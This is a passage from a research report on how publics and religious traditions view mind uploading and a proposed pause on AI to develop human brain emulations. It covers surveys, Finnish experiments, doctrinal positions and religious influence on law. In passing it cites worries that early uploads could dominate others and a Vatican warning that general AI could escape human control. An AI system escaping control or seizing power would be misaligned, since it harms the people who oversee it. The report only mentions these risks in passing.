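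Seventy percent also supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which uses the main AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023, gives nearly the same figure, 69%. Pauketat and colleagues had told their respondents that "robots/AIs" included "virtual copies of human brains". Read literally, the answers mean that seven in ten people wanted to ban any emulation that could feel, though few of them can have been thinking about emulation when they answered. Some may also have wanted the ban for the AI's own sake, since in the 2021 survey exact digital copies of human brains attracted more moral concern than some other kinds of AI.

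The other national survey found milder opposition. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy used an online sample of 1,015 American adults, with quotas for age, sex, race, education, income and region. In February 2024 they asked how much people supported developing technology to upload human minds to a computer system, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The average was 1.72, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the public was slightly below the midpoint of 2. Support for making other planets habitable was higher, averaging 2.28, so people weren't just rejecting anything that sounded like science fiction.

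Men and younger people were more supportive, and people with higher incomes were less so. Religiosity and political ideology made no detectable difference. Uploading does not yet seem to divide American liberals from conservatives, though it easily could if politicians took sides.

People who watched science fiction more often were also more supportive. Support was 0.31 higher with each step up a four-point viewing scale, a difference of about 0.9 between people who rarely watched it and people who watched nearly every day. Following science news had a stronger association, at 0.42 per step. Brewer and Cuddy can't tell whether films and news persuade people or whether people who already like technology choose them. The second explanation looks at least as likely for science fiction, because its stories about emulation are often warnings. In *Uploading the Future*, a dissertation on how the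 genre portrays emulation, Smith (2026) found frequent themes of exploitation, inequality and loss of self.

### What the Finnish experiments measured

Most psychological research on uploading comes from one group at the University of Helsinki, and nearly all of it uses the same story. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time and copy each cell's function to a computer. When the machines finish, they shut down, his body collapses, and he then wakes up inside the computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec sketched this procedure in 1988.

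*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported how 952 people judged the scientist. Participants rated statements about, for example, whether he had acted morally and whether he should be punished, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for approval or disapproval. The score measures how people judged one man's experiment on himself, not the share of people for or against uploading, so it can't be compared with a poll result.

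The first sample was 268 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The other samples were Finnish. The group set up a temporary laboratory in a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, and tested 160 visitors there, then another 221. It also emailed student associations across Finland and received 303 usable answers, 221 of them from women.

In every sample, people who cared more about purity (the feeling that some acts are degrading or indecent even if they hurt nobody) were less approving. People who enjoyed science fiction were more approving. The table gives the change in approval, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point increase in each trait, with the other traits in the calculation held constant. The signs for the American sample are reversed because the researchers measured disapproval in that sample.

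| Sample | Purity | Sexual disgust | Science fiction | Variation in approval explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans, Mechanical Turk | −0.25 | Not in the calculation | +0.10 | 20% |
| 160 library visitors, Espoo | −0.27 | Not in the calculation | +0.24 | 31% |
| 221 library visitors, Espoo | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 | 32% |
| 303 Finnish students | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 | 9% |

These effects are modest. A library visitor who scored three points higher than another on purity would typically approve about 0.8 points less. The strangest result is the link with sexual disgust, and the reason for it is still unclear. Respondents rate, for instance, how disgusting it would be to hear two strangers having sex, and the researchers suggest that a biological aversion may lie behind the moral one. They report that the link remained when they took political conservatism into account, so sexual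 disgust does not seem to be just a sign of social conservatism.

Older people disapproved more. In both library samples, when the analysis included only age and sex, approval was about 0.02 points lower for each additional year of age, or roughly 0.8 points lower at 70 than at 30. Much of this difference shrank or vanished once science fiction and moral values were added. Religious Americans also approved less, but among the Finns religion had no separate effect once moral values were accounted for.

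The team also randomly assigned the first group of library visitors to read that the scientist's mind moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ detectably between the four. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to moving a mind, wherever it ends up. That may be right, but with only about 40 people reading each version, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. A second experiment found no effect from saying that the scientist's heart had stopped, or from describing how he felt afterwards.

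People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, which fits the idea that it appeals as a way to avoid dying. The article also concludes that people who condemn suicide approve more, but that conclusion is backwards if the article describes its suicide scale correctly. It says high scores mean accepting suicide, and people with high scores approved of uploading more. This link disappeared when the researchers added moral values to the analysis.

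### Machiavellians and people who believe in an afterlife

The group's two later studies use the same 1,007 people, so they count as one sample. The group recruited these participants, all native English speakers, through Prolific, another website for paid research. Their average age was 38, and about 60% had a degree. Of those originally recruited, 65% called themselves atheist or agnostic, which makes them far more secular than the American public.

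Some AI safety researchers worry that callous people would be the first to upload themselves and would then use their new abilities to dominate everyone else. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested whether such people approve of uploading more than others do. They predicted that people with stronger psychopathic traits would, but found no such link. They did find a link with Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's own benefit. Utilitarian judgement accounted for part of this link. More Machiavellian participants were readier to sacrifice one person to save several in moral dilemmas, and those who were readier to do so approved more of uploading.

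This result matters because the safety of a pause for emulation would depend on who became the first emulations. But approving of a fictional scientist isn't the same as wanting to be uploaded, and a government project would presumably choose its volunteers. The result is a reason to screen those volunteers, but only weak evidence that most people who like uploading are dangerous.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) compares the same participants by what they believed happens after death. On a scale from 1 to 7:

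- The 298 people who thought consciousness ends at death averaged 4.58.
- The 369 who were uncertain averaged 4.21.
- The 340 who believed in some kind of survival averaged 3.91.

The whole sample therefore averaged about 4.2, just on the approving side of the midpoint. Even believers in an afterlife were close to neutral, so these differences hardly amount to religious opposition. Approval was also lower among people with a strong sense of "existential mattering", the feeling that one's life is significant in the universe, but the correlation was only −0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in approval.

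This sample slightly approved of uploading, while Brewer and Cuddy's national survey found slight opposition. The two results are hard to compare because the questions differed and the Prolific group was younger, and younger people like uploading more in nearly every study. The national survey is the better guide for a government that wants to know how its whole population would react.

### The British research

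The British evidence comes from an online survey of 82 people by Angela Thornton of the University of Nottingham in 2020. *Mind uploading*, the public record of the data, gives the respondents' location as "mainly UK". Just over a quarter said they would upload their minds if their bodies were dying, and almost twice as many said they would not.

Thornton's later work is less clearly British. NCRM (2023), a British centre for research methods, announced a talk in which Thornton would present interviews with a "global panel". *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), the largest study, recruited 128 people on Prolific, some of whom spoke English as a second language. Participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded men, using clips from *Upload*, a television comedy, and *Soma*, a much bleaker video game. Afterwards,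 38% said they would upload if their bodies were dying.

*Our futures in mind uploading* (Thornton, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind this research, concludes that people have become more favourable to mind uploading. The two figures for willingness to upload only weakly support this. They differ by about 12 points, and the samples are so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 13. The second group had also just spent an hour with sympathetic uploaded characters, and there was no comparison group that hadn't.

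The study is more useful for showing what people hoped for and feared. Thornton and colleagues asked participants to rank their top three from a list of 13 attractions, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Being there for loved ones after death scored highest, with 165 points. Preserving brilliant minds, perhaps the closest to what advocates of a pause for emulation want, got 59, and enhanced mental ability got 32. The greatest worry was mental abuse or torture, with 95 points. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. That last figure may be awkward for supporters of emulation, because much of an emulation's usefulness for research comes from how easily its operator could copy it.

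The table puts all of these samples together. "Prolific" means that the published study does not give a country.

| Study | Where the people came from | Number | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | United States, weighted to the census | 1,099 | Support for future uploading | 59% opposed |
| Brewer and Cuddy, 2024 | United States, population quotas | 1,015 | Support for developing the technology | 1.72 out of 4, slightly opposed |
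| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 | United States, Mechanical Turk | 268 | Was the scientist wrong? | Purity and religion went with disapproval |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 | Finland, a library and student groups | 684 | Was the scientist right? | Purity went with disapproval, science fiction with approval |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2021, reused in 2023 | Prolific, native English speakers | 1,007 | Was the scientist right? | About 4.2 out of 7, near neutral |
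| Thornton, 2020 | Mainly Britain | 82 | Would you upload if dying? | Just over a quarter would |
| Thornton and colleagues, 2023–24 | Prolific | 128 | Would you upload if dying? | 38% would |

### China, Japan and the other countries without a poll

No Chinese poll on uploading or digital immortality appears to have been published. Chinese philosophers do write about the subject, but their arguments don't show what the Chinese public thinks. Wang argues in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that uploading can't preserve a person, whether or not the upload is conscious. An upload without consciousness would not be worth having, and a conscious upload's consciousness would be its own, not the original person's.

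It is unclear whether anyone has polled the public about uploading in Russia, India, Japan or the Arabic-speaking countries. Japan does have related research, such as *A comparative analysis of attitudes toward neuroscience* by Shineha, Ishida and colleagues, which compared the views of the Japanese public and neuroscientists on the use of information from the brain. But someone could easily accept a machine that reads brain activity and still object to one that runs a copy of the brain.

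### Surveys about cryonics, implants and enhancement

In countries where nobody has asked about uploading, attitudes to related technologies offer some clues. The broadest evidence is on gene editing, which Pew Research Center asked about in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, including Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not China. In the median country, 70% thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 14% thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. India was the main exception, with nearly two thirds accepting editing for intelligence.

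Research on brain technology has found a similar pattern. Thornton and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people were more willing to accept devices that restored normal abilities than devices that raised them above normal. Emulation as a route to safe AI would fall into the less popular group, because it aims to produce researchers more capable than any living person. These surveys suggest that most publics would start out sceptical and that India's might not, but this is a guess. Some of the opposition to editing babies' genes probably arises because babies can't consent, and that objection wouldn't apply to adults who volunteer for emulation.

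In a 2016 Pew survey, roughly two thirds of Americans said they would not want a brain chip that improves healthy people's concentration. *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reports a later Pew survey of 10,260 adults, in which six in ten said they would consider an implant if they could turn it on and off. That option probably explains much of the difference. In the uploading scenario most researchers use, people have no such control, because the body is gone, they can't go back, and whoever runs the computer can switch them on or off.

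Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, resembles uploading more closely because it also promises life after the body fails. Kaiser, Gross and colleagues (2014) surveyed the German public about it in *Attitudes and Acceptance toward the Technology of Cryonics in Germany*. The first question in their questionnaire, *Representative population survey*, explains what cryonics is. Pollsters in any country could explain uploading in the same way. But a person can agree to cryonics without believing that a computer could ever be conscious, so approval of cryonics doesn't establish approval of uploading.

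Surveys of experts have asked about feasibility, but an expert could think the technology likely to work and still want it banned. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports that 334 American doctors gave preservation a 25% chance of working under ideal conditions. In Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead*, the median neuroscientist put the probability of recovering memories from a well-preserved brain at around 40%.

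### People answer questions they have never thought about

Most people have never had a reason to form an opinion on uploading. Even in Thornton's 2023–24 sample, only 31% called themselves very or extremely aware of it. People asked about something unfamiliar often answer on the spot, based on whatever the words bring to mind. In an American experiment from the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it.

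The AIMS survey shows that the problem affects questions about AI too. Of those with an opinion, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI, but 37% agreed that they opposed it. The total is 108%, so some people seem to have agreed with both statements. AI was constantly in the news in the summer of 2023 and uploading was not, so answers about uploading are probably even less stable. Pauketat and colleagues also included invented names such as "Talos Systems" when they asked which AI companies people had heard of, to find out who would claim knowledge they didn't have. A survey on emulation could do the same with an imaginary brain technology.

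The links with age and science fiction recur across samples, so the answers aren't random. But the 59% opposition to uploading looks more like a first reaction than a settled view, and it could rise or fall a lot once governments and newspapers began to argue about it. Opposition to nuclear power or genetically modified food is much firmer, because people have had decades to make up their minds.

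### Living forever and making AI safe are different questions

Nearly every study presents uploading as something a person does to escape death. The scientist in the Finnish story acts only for his own benefit. Thornton asked people what they would do if they were dying. The AIMS question with arguments on both sides comes closest to describing a public purpose, since it mentions greater intelligence and improving the world, but not AI risk. No known study has asked people to judge uploading as a way to avoid building superintelligent AI.

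People's opinions of uploading for immortality and uploading for research could differ a lot. Someone who finds digital immortality selfish or unnatural might accept uploading a few volunteers to prevent a catastrophe, just as people accept risks in medical research that they would never take for fun. Someone who would love to join dead relatives in a pleasant virtual world might be horrified by a laboratory that ran 10,000 copies of a mathematician at high speed. In Thornton's ranking, the top attraction was staying with loved ones and the top fear was mental abuse. A research programme would offer little time with loved ones and would have to work hard to rule out abuse.

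People might also tolerate emulations without wanting to become one, or want the option for themselves but object to their government paying for it. A treaty would depend on what people will tolerate and pay for, but the existing studies mostly measure moral approval or personal interest.

### The survey nobody has done

A better survey would show each respondent one of four descriptions of a pause, chosen at random. All four would describe a treaty with inspections that binds every country, including the United States and China. The descriptions would differ only in how long the pause lasts and what it is for.

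| Description | Length | Purpose | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not stated | Not stated | – |
| B | Several decades | Not stated | The effect of a long wait |
| C | Several decades | To let researchers find a way to make superintelligent AI safe | The effect of having a purpose |
| D | Several decades | To let researchers develop emulated humans, who would then work on making AI safe | The effect of emulation |

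Suppose 50% supported description A and only 30% supported D. Without B and C, nobody could tell whether people disliked emulation or just the wait. If support was 31% for both B and C, emulation itself would have barely reduced support.

Respondents would need a short, neutral explanation of emulation and an easy way to answer "no opinion". Pollsters should then ask whether people would prefer mandatory safety standards, since offering that alternative greatly reduced American support for a halt. They could also show everyone the best arguments on each side and repeat the main question. If people changed their answers after two minutes of reading, that would suggest they had made up the first ones. In China, a list experiment could check whether people were hiding their views.

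The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let *p* be the level of support and *d* the difference. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each description needs about

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people. With support near 50% and a difference of 5 percentage points, that is 0.5 × 7.85 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per description and 6,280 per country. Asking in the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would take 37,680 people, fewer than the Melbourne team surveyed.

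The calculation assumes a simple random sample and a single comparison. A strict correction for the table's three comparisons would raise the number to about 2,100 people per description. Testing whether emulation as a purpose reduces support by five points more in China than in the United States would take about 3,140 people per description in each country, because the chance errors from both countries add together.

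## How do religious traditions judge uploading, and where do they influence policy?

Most people have no settled opinion on uploading, so the first people they trust to comment on it could be very influential, and in many countries some of these will be religious leaders. Few religious authorities have ruled on uploading, but most traditions have doctrines about whether a person could survive it, whether anyone may destroy a body in the attempt, and whether a copied mind would have a conscience. The question of survival matters less than the other two for a pause meant to allow emulation, because an emulation could help make AI safe even if it were not the same person as the volunteer.

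### Catholic teaching on body and soul

In Catholic teaching, the soul makes matter into a living human being, so body and soul form a single nature. The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith restated this in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved. Catholics believe that the soul survives death, but the note follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that it is unnatural for the soul to be separated from the body. Catholics also expect God to raise their bodies. On this view, a record of someone's brain would contain neither the soul nor the living body. *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, a Catholic critique of digital immortality, concludes that digitalisation would produce "replicas of the dead".

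A year later the Vatican published the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which is largely about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. The commission, an advisory body, approved the text unanimously. It objects to treating self-awareness as information that could move to digital media "more resistant than human flesh", and compares this to Gnosticism, a group of ancient beliefs in which salvation meant escaping the material world. It also fears that enhancement would create a superior class of humans and leave everyone else to die out, and asks who would have the power to decide. That last worry applies to emulation even if nobody is seeking immortality.

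Neither document forbids emulation research or considers it as a way to make AI safe. The Church allows people to donate their bodies to science, so it could plausibly accept scanning a brain after death. It would almost certainly reject a procedure that killed a volunteer.

Catholic teaching more seriously challenges the main reason to prefer emulation, which is that the copy would keep human values. The Dicastery holds that machines can't currently reproduce moral discernment, and that even an AI that seemed truly intelligent would only perform functions. If an emulation is just software imitating a person, a Catholic has little reason to trust its conscience more than another AI's.

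The Vatican might still support an AI pause while opposing mind uploading as its purpose. The International Theological Commission warns that developers sometimes pursue general AI without enough caution, and that it could escape human control.

Some Catholics think the Vatican is too defensive about AI. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Delio (2026), a Catholic sister and theologian, objects to Pope Leo XIV's instruction, in an encyclical on AI, to "remain profoundly human". She argues that this treats human nature as finished when it is still evolving. She draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected technology to join human minds into a richer collective consciousness, but she also uses his work to reject technology as an escape from the individual body. Even this criticism of the Vatican favours connecting living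 people and offers little support for uploading them.

### Protestant, Orthodox and transhumanist Christians

Žalec (2025), in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, points out that most supporters of uploading are materialists, yet they have to assume that a mind can leave the material it is made of. Žalec argues that a mind is inseparable from its living body. Many Christian theologians agree, though they believe in souls. Chiriac, in *The Dilemmas of Moral Autonomy in the Transfer of Human Consciousness*, compares Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox thought and finds that transferring a person is conceptually impossible under all three.

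Evangelicals usually start from the belief that God made humans in his image. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023) bases human worth on people being "image bearers". A 2019 statement of principles by American evangelical leaders goes further and says that no technology should have human identity, worth or moral agency. Read literally, that rules out treating an emulation as a person or letting it make moral decisions. Žalec asks how many copies of one person could correspond to the image of God, which would be a difficult question for a research programme that wanted thousands of copies.

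Evangelicals have other reasons to value the body. Chia (2023), a theologian in Singapore, contrasts uploading with the Christian hope that God will resurrect the dead. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On the Nature and Importance of the Physically Gathered Church* (2026), a resolution about worship, warns that technology may confuse "the goodness of embodied existence". The resolution suggests that the largest Protestant denomination in the United States would object to uploading, although it does not rule on the question.

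In a television interview about transhumanism, Patriarch Daniel, the head of the Bulgarian Orthodox Church, called the transfer of consciousness to a digital medium "a complete misconception", according to spzh.eu's *Bulgarian Patriarch*. He reasoned that God takes the soul at death and no medium can replace it. Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople, whom many Orthodox Christians regard as their spiritual leader, warned in May 2025 of an "impending robotocracy", Newsday reported. Orthodox leaders, like the Vatican, may be easier to persuade about the pause than about uploading.

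Russian Orthodoxy also produced one of the earliest religious arguments for defeating death with science. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian, thought people had a duty to use technology to resurrect their ancestors. *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection* (Dumsday) describes the 1917 response by Bulgakov, a leading Orthodox theologian. Fedorov wanted the dead back in their bodies, so even he might not have approved of running them on computers.

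A few Christians are more welcoming. The Catholic Herald (2025) quotes the theologian Ron Cole-Turner, who sees something inherently Christian in transhumanism because both hope for a radical transformation of humanity. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, can draw on more doctrine. Latter-day Saint scripture describes spirit as a refined kind of matter, and the church teaches that people can become like God. But in the same scripture, complete joy depends on the union of spirit and body, so a Mormon who accepted uploading would probably see it as a step toward a new body.

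### Islamic and Jewish law

Sunni and Shia Muslims believe that the soul leaves the body at death and that God will raise the dead. According to the Quran, people know only a little about the soul, which gives jurists a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have copied one. Both branches forbid suicide, so a scan that killed a volunteer would be very hard to justify.

No leading Sunni or Shia authority appears to have ruled on uploading. Their rulings on brain death are the nearest guide, since they affect when a scan could begin. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from Muslim countries, accepted that a person whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped working is legally dead. The following year, a council of scholars in Mecca let doctors switch off such a patient's ventilator but held that death comes only when the heart and breathing stop. Shia jurists are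 divided too. Ayatollah Khomeini allowed organ donation from brain-dead patients in Iran, while Ayatollah Sistani, the most senior Shia cleric in Iraq, does not regard such patients as dead.

In Islamic thought, the best arguments for accepting uploading come from old debates about resurrection. Al-Ghazali, an eleventh-century Sunni theologian, argued that God could return a soul to a body made of different matter. Mulla Sadra, a seventeenth-century Shia philosopher, held that the soul begins with the body but outgrows it, so a person's identity doesn't depend on keeping the same body. Both views allow someone to live again in new material, but they require the soul to continue, and copying a brain's structure would not move the soul.

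Jewish law has an unusually direct precedent in the golem, an artificial man. In the Talmud, the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man can't speak, Zeira realises what he is and returns him to dust. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer. He decided it could not, reasoning that Zeira would not have destroyed the man if that were murder.

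A Jewish supporter of emulation could use the same story. Zeira's evidence was that the golem did not speak, but an emulation would speak fluently. In Jewish law, the duty to save a life also overrides nearly every other commandment, which could justify research meant to prevent a catastrophe. The duty would justify much less if the danger were remote or another method worked as well.

### Hindu, Buddhist and Confucian accounts of the person

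In the Bhagavad Gita, one of the best-known Hindu scriptures, the self discards a worn-out body and takes a new one as a person changes clothes. This resembles uploading, but several major schools of Hindu philosophy hold that the mind belongs to the material world and the true self only witnesses it. On their view, a computer could copy someone's memories and reasoning without copying the self. The self also would not need the computer, because it survives death.

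Hindu tradition does include stories of people changing bodies. In one legend, the philosopher Shankara enters the corpse of a king and lives in it for a while. The clearest philosophical dissent comes from the Charvaka school, ancient Indian materialists who thought physical ingredients produce consciousness the way fermentation produces alcohol. Their view makes an artificial mind easier to imagine, but they used it to argue that a person ends with the body. The school died out centuries ago.

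Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena compares a person to a chariot, because "chariot" is only a name for parts arranged in a certain way. He compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. Nothing solid crosses over, but the second flame depends on the first. A Buddhist therefore needn't object that an upload lacks the original's soul.

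In a conversation with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the machine became a suitable basis for one. He joked that a computer scientist might be reborn in a computer. This is probably the most open statement by a major religious leader, but it describes rebirth in a machine rather than copying a brain, which might produce a machine that no stream of consciousness ever entered.

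Confucian teaching focuses more on family duties than on souls. The *Classic of Filial Piety* says that children receive their bodies from their parents and must not harm them, so destroying one's brain to make a copy would be a serious breach. Descendants also owe their ancestors proper rites, and it is unclear how they could mourn a grandfather whose upload still answered their questions. But Confucius praised people who gave up their lives for humaneness, and the modern Confucian bioethicist Ruiping Fan accepts some genetic enhancement if it respects the family's values. A family that agreed to a relative's sacrifice for the public good would have a respectable Confucian argument for it.

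### Are Asian traditions more open to uploading?

The doctrines above only partly support a claim often made by writers on technology, that Asian cultures will accept artificial minds more easily because they draw a weaker line between people and things. Buddhism teaches that there is no permanent self, which removes the objection that a copy would not really be the same person, but also the reason to want a copy. Buddhists also regard craving for continued existence as a cause of suffering and aim to end the cycle of rebirth, so a digital life lasting ten thousand years could make that suffering worse.

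The medical record doesn't suggest general openness either. Japan first allowed transplants from brain-dead donors in 1997, decades after the United States and after a long public argument over whether a person with a beating heart could be dead. At first, the law required both the donor's written consent and the family's agreement. People who doubt that a person exists entirely in the brain may be even more doubtful that one could exist in a model of it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also did not share India's acceptance of gene editing for intelligence.

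Taiwan offers a better reason for optimism. Many families there were reluctant to let anyone cut up a relative's body. From the mid-1990s Tzu Chi, a large Buddhist charity, asked its followers to leave their bodies to medical students, whom it taught to honour the donors as "silent mentors". Thousands signed up. Tzu Chi presented donation as a gift to others, which fits Buddhist ethics much better than a plan to live forever. A public appeal for emulation volunteers might work the same way, although, unlike body donors, these volunteers would be run at high speed as emulations and asked to solve alignment.

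### What belief in an afterlife can predict

Belief in an afterlife may offer another way to compare countries, though the psychological literature on uploading is small. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, people who believed in an afterlife approved of uploading less than people who did not, by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report on 36 countries, the share of people who thought life after death definitely or probably exists ranged from more than eight in ten in Indonesia to about four in ten in Sweden.

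Even if the psychological link held everywhere, afterlife belief would be a poor predictor of national opinion. If 80% of people believed in an afterlife in one country and 40% in another, and everyone else rejected the idea, average approval would be about 0.27 points lower in the more religious country (0.4 × 0.67). That difference is small, less than half the 0.67-point gap between individual believers and non-believers.

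The effect of religion on attitudes to uploading probably isn't universal. Only 2% of the participants, all native English speakers, were polytheists. The researchers grouped people who expected reincarnation with people who expected to live on without it, although the two beliefs could have opposite effects on attitudes to a new body. The same group's earlier Finnish samples had shown no separate effect of religion. In the researchers' scenario, the scientist's body died so that nobody would imagine two copies of the same mind, so some believers may have been condemning what they saw as suicide.

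Surveys of belief also miss much of religion in Asia. Pew found in 2021 that only about 40% of Indian Hindus believed in reincarnation, even though it is central to most Hindu scripture. Its 2025 report did not cover China, Taiwan, Russia or the Gulf. In the World Values Survey, only a small minority in China say they believe in life after death, yet about three quarters of Chinese adults visit a family grave in a typical year. Someone who denies an afterlife but brings food to a grandmother's tomb might have strong feelings about a digital version of her, but the English-speaking sample doesn't show what those feelings would be.

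### Where religious bodies have changed the law

A religious doctrine matters to a treaty only if someone can get a government to act on it. Laws on embryos, organ donation and dying are the best evidence of where this happens because, like uploading, they raise questions about what a person is and who may experiment on one.

**The United States.** About 23% of American adults are evangelical Protestants and 19% are Catholics. Religious conservatives have had more success in stopping public funding for research than in banning it. Since 1996 Congress has refused to fund research that destroys human embryos, but privately funded laboratories have continued it. Religious conservatives have had less success against technologies that many families want. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos were children under state law, which led clinics to suspend in vitro fertilisation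 (IVF). Within three weeks the state's Republican legislature passed a law protecting the clinics. That June the Southern Baptists voted to oppose IVF, but the resolution was non-binding, according to Catholic News Agency's *Southern Baptist Convention approves resolution opposing IVF*. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to find ways to expand access to IVF.

Emulation looks more like embryo research than like IVF, because it would need public money for decades and no large group of patients would be waiting for it.

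**Italy, Poland and the European Union.** Italy banned donor eggs, donor sperm and embryo research in 2004. When campaigners forced a referendum on loosening the law, Catholic bishops urged people not to vote, and about a quarter of voters turned out, half the number needed for a valid result. The constitutional court later struck down the ban on donors and several other limits. In Poland, a government close to the Church ended state funding for IVF in 2016, and its successor restored it in 2024. Catholic countries have also influenced EU policy. In 2006, after Poland and others objected to stem-cell funding, EU governments agreed not to pay for research steps that destroy embryos. These cases suggest that religious influence in Europe can delay research or cut its funding, but courts and elections often reverse these restrictions.

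**The Gulf states and Israel.** Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars permitted organ donation in 1982, which opened the way for transplants. The king appoints the council's members, so it is more likely to approve royal policy than to overturn it. Israel's religious parties are more independent because governments often need their votes. Parliament recognised brain death in 2008, after the law's supporters worked with leading rabbis on how doctors should confirm it. Other ultra-Orthodox rabbis still rejected the law. Israel's case shows that religious leaders may accept a disputed technology once they can set conditions on it.

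**India.** No single authority speaks for Hindus, and India recognised brain death in 1994 without a major religious dispute. But smaller religious communities can mobilise quickly. When a court in Rajasthan outlawed the Jain practice of fasting to death in 2015, Jains protested in several states, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within weeks.

In Russia, the Orthodox Church has excellent access to power. In January 2025 Patriarch Kirill addressed legislators inside the State Duma and thanked them for inviting him again (*Доклад Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на XIII Рождественских Парламентских встречах*, 2025). The church is also developing its own bioethics, and its governing synod adopted a position on gene therapy and genetic testing in July 2026 (OrthoChristian, *Russian Synod adopts document on gene therapy and genetic diagnostics*, 2026). When conservative believers feared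 that taxpayer numbers were a mark of the Antichrist, the state exempted church organisations but kept the numbers. The government would probably treat objections to uploading in much the same way.

China's Communist Party has supervised religion directly since 2018, and official associations run the five recognised faiths. A Chinese bishop or abbot is therefore very unlikely to campaign against a treaty that Beijing wants. Custom, however, can restrain the government. China still had no national law recognising brain death in 2025, and one reason doctors often cite is families' reluctance to accept a death before the heart stops.

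### Veto, constituency or neither

A religious veto is the power of clergy to block a treaty on their own authority. Iran comes close to this, because six of the twelve members of its Guardian Council are Islamic jurists and the council can reject any law. None of the governments that a moratorium needs has anything comparable. A religious constituency is weaker, and consists of voters, parties or official clergy whose opposition would hurt a government politically. The table applies these terms to the governments whose refusal would do the most damage. Its last column is a judgement, since none of these groups has campaigned on emulation.

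| Government | Religious influence | Basis | Likely effect on a pause for emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong constituency | Evangelical and Catholic voters, a record of blocking research funds | Could defeat the treaty in the Senate or cut off money for emulation |
| China | Neither | The Party controls religious bodies | Little, though families' customs could limit who volunteers |
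| Taiwan | Weak constituency | Buddhist charities with wide public trust, a small Christian minority | Could help or hinder recruitment more than ratification |
| Netherlands | Small constituency | Christian parties that coalitions sometimes need | Could demand limits on research |
| South Korea | Constituency | Christians are over a quarter of the population, with organised Protestant lobbies | Could delay approval |
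| Japan | Weak constituency | Religious groups with political ties, long caution over brain death | Could raise demands for strict consent rules |
| Gulf states | Constituency inside the state | Rulers appoint or oversee senior clergy | Rulers would want a favourable ruling and could probably get one |

Small religious groups have influenced policy in two of these countries. In 2017 a Dutch coalition with a majority of one seat depended on ChristenUnie, a Protestant party with five seats, and shelved a plan to let scientists create embryos for research. In South Korea, Protestant churches have helped block a general anti-discrimination law since 2007.

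Among these governments, religion could plausibly decide the outcome only in the United States, where 34 senators could defeat a treaty. Many religious conservatives distrust technology companies and could be valuable allies for an AI pause, but their support would be much harder to keep if the treaty's stated purpose were to copy human minds.

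## How do national research programmes and technological cultures treat uploading?

No major government has yet proposed to pay for emulation, and religious voters could stop an American government from doing so. None seems to have a policy on uploading, so the best guide to how they might react is what they already fund, restrict and celebrate.

This evidence is easy to misread because commentators often conflate three attitudes: enthusiasm for AI, acceptance of neurotechnology (devices and methods that measure or change activity in the nervous system) as a branch of medicine, and willingness to create digital persons (software that the law or the public treats as a person). Under a pause for emulation, governments would be asked to hold AI back and create something very like digital persons. Heavy spending on AI or a busy brain-implant industry therefore doesn't show that a country would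 accept such a pause.

### What governments pay for

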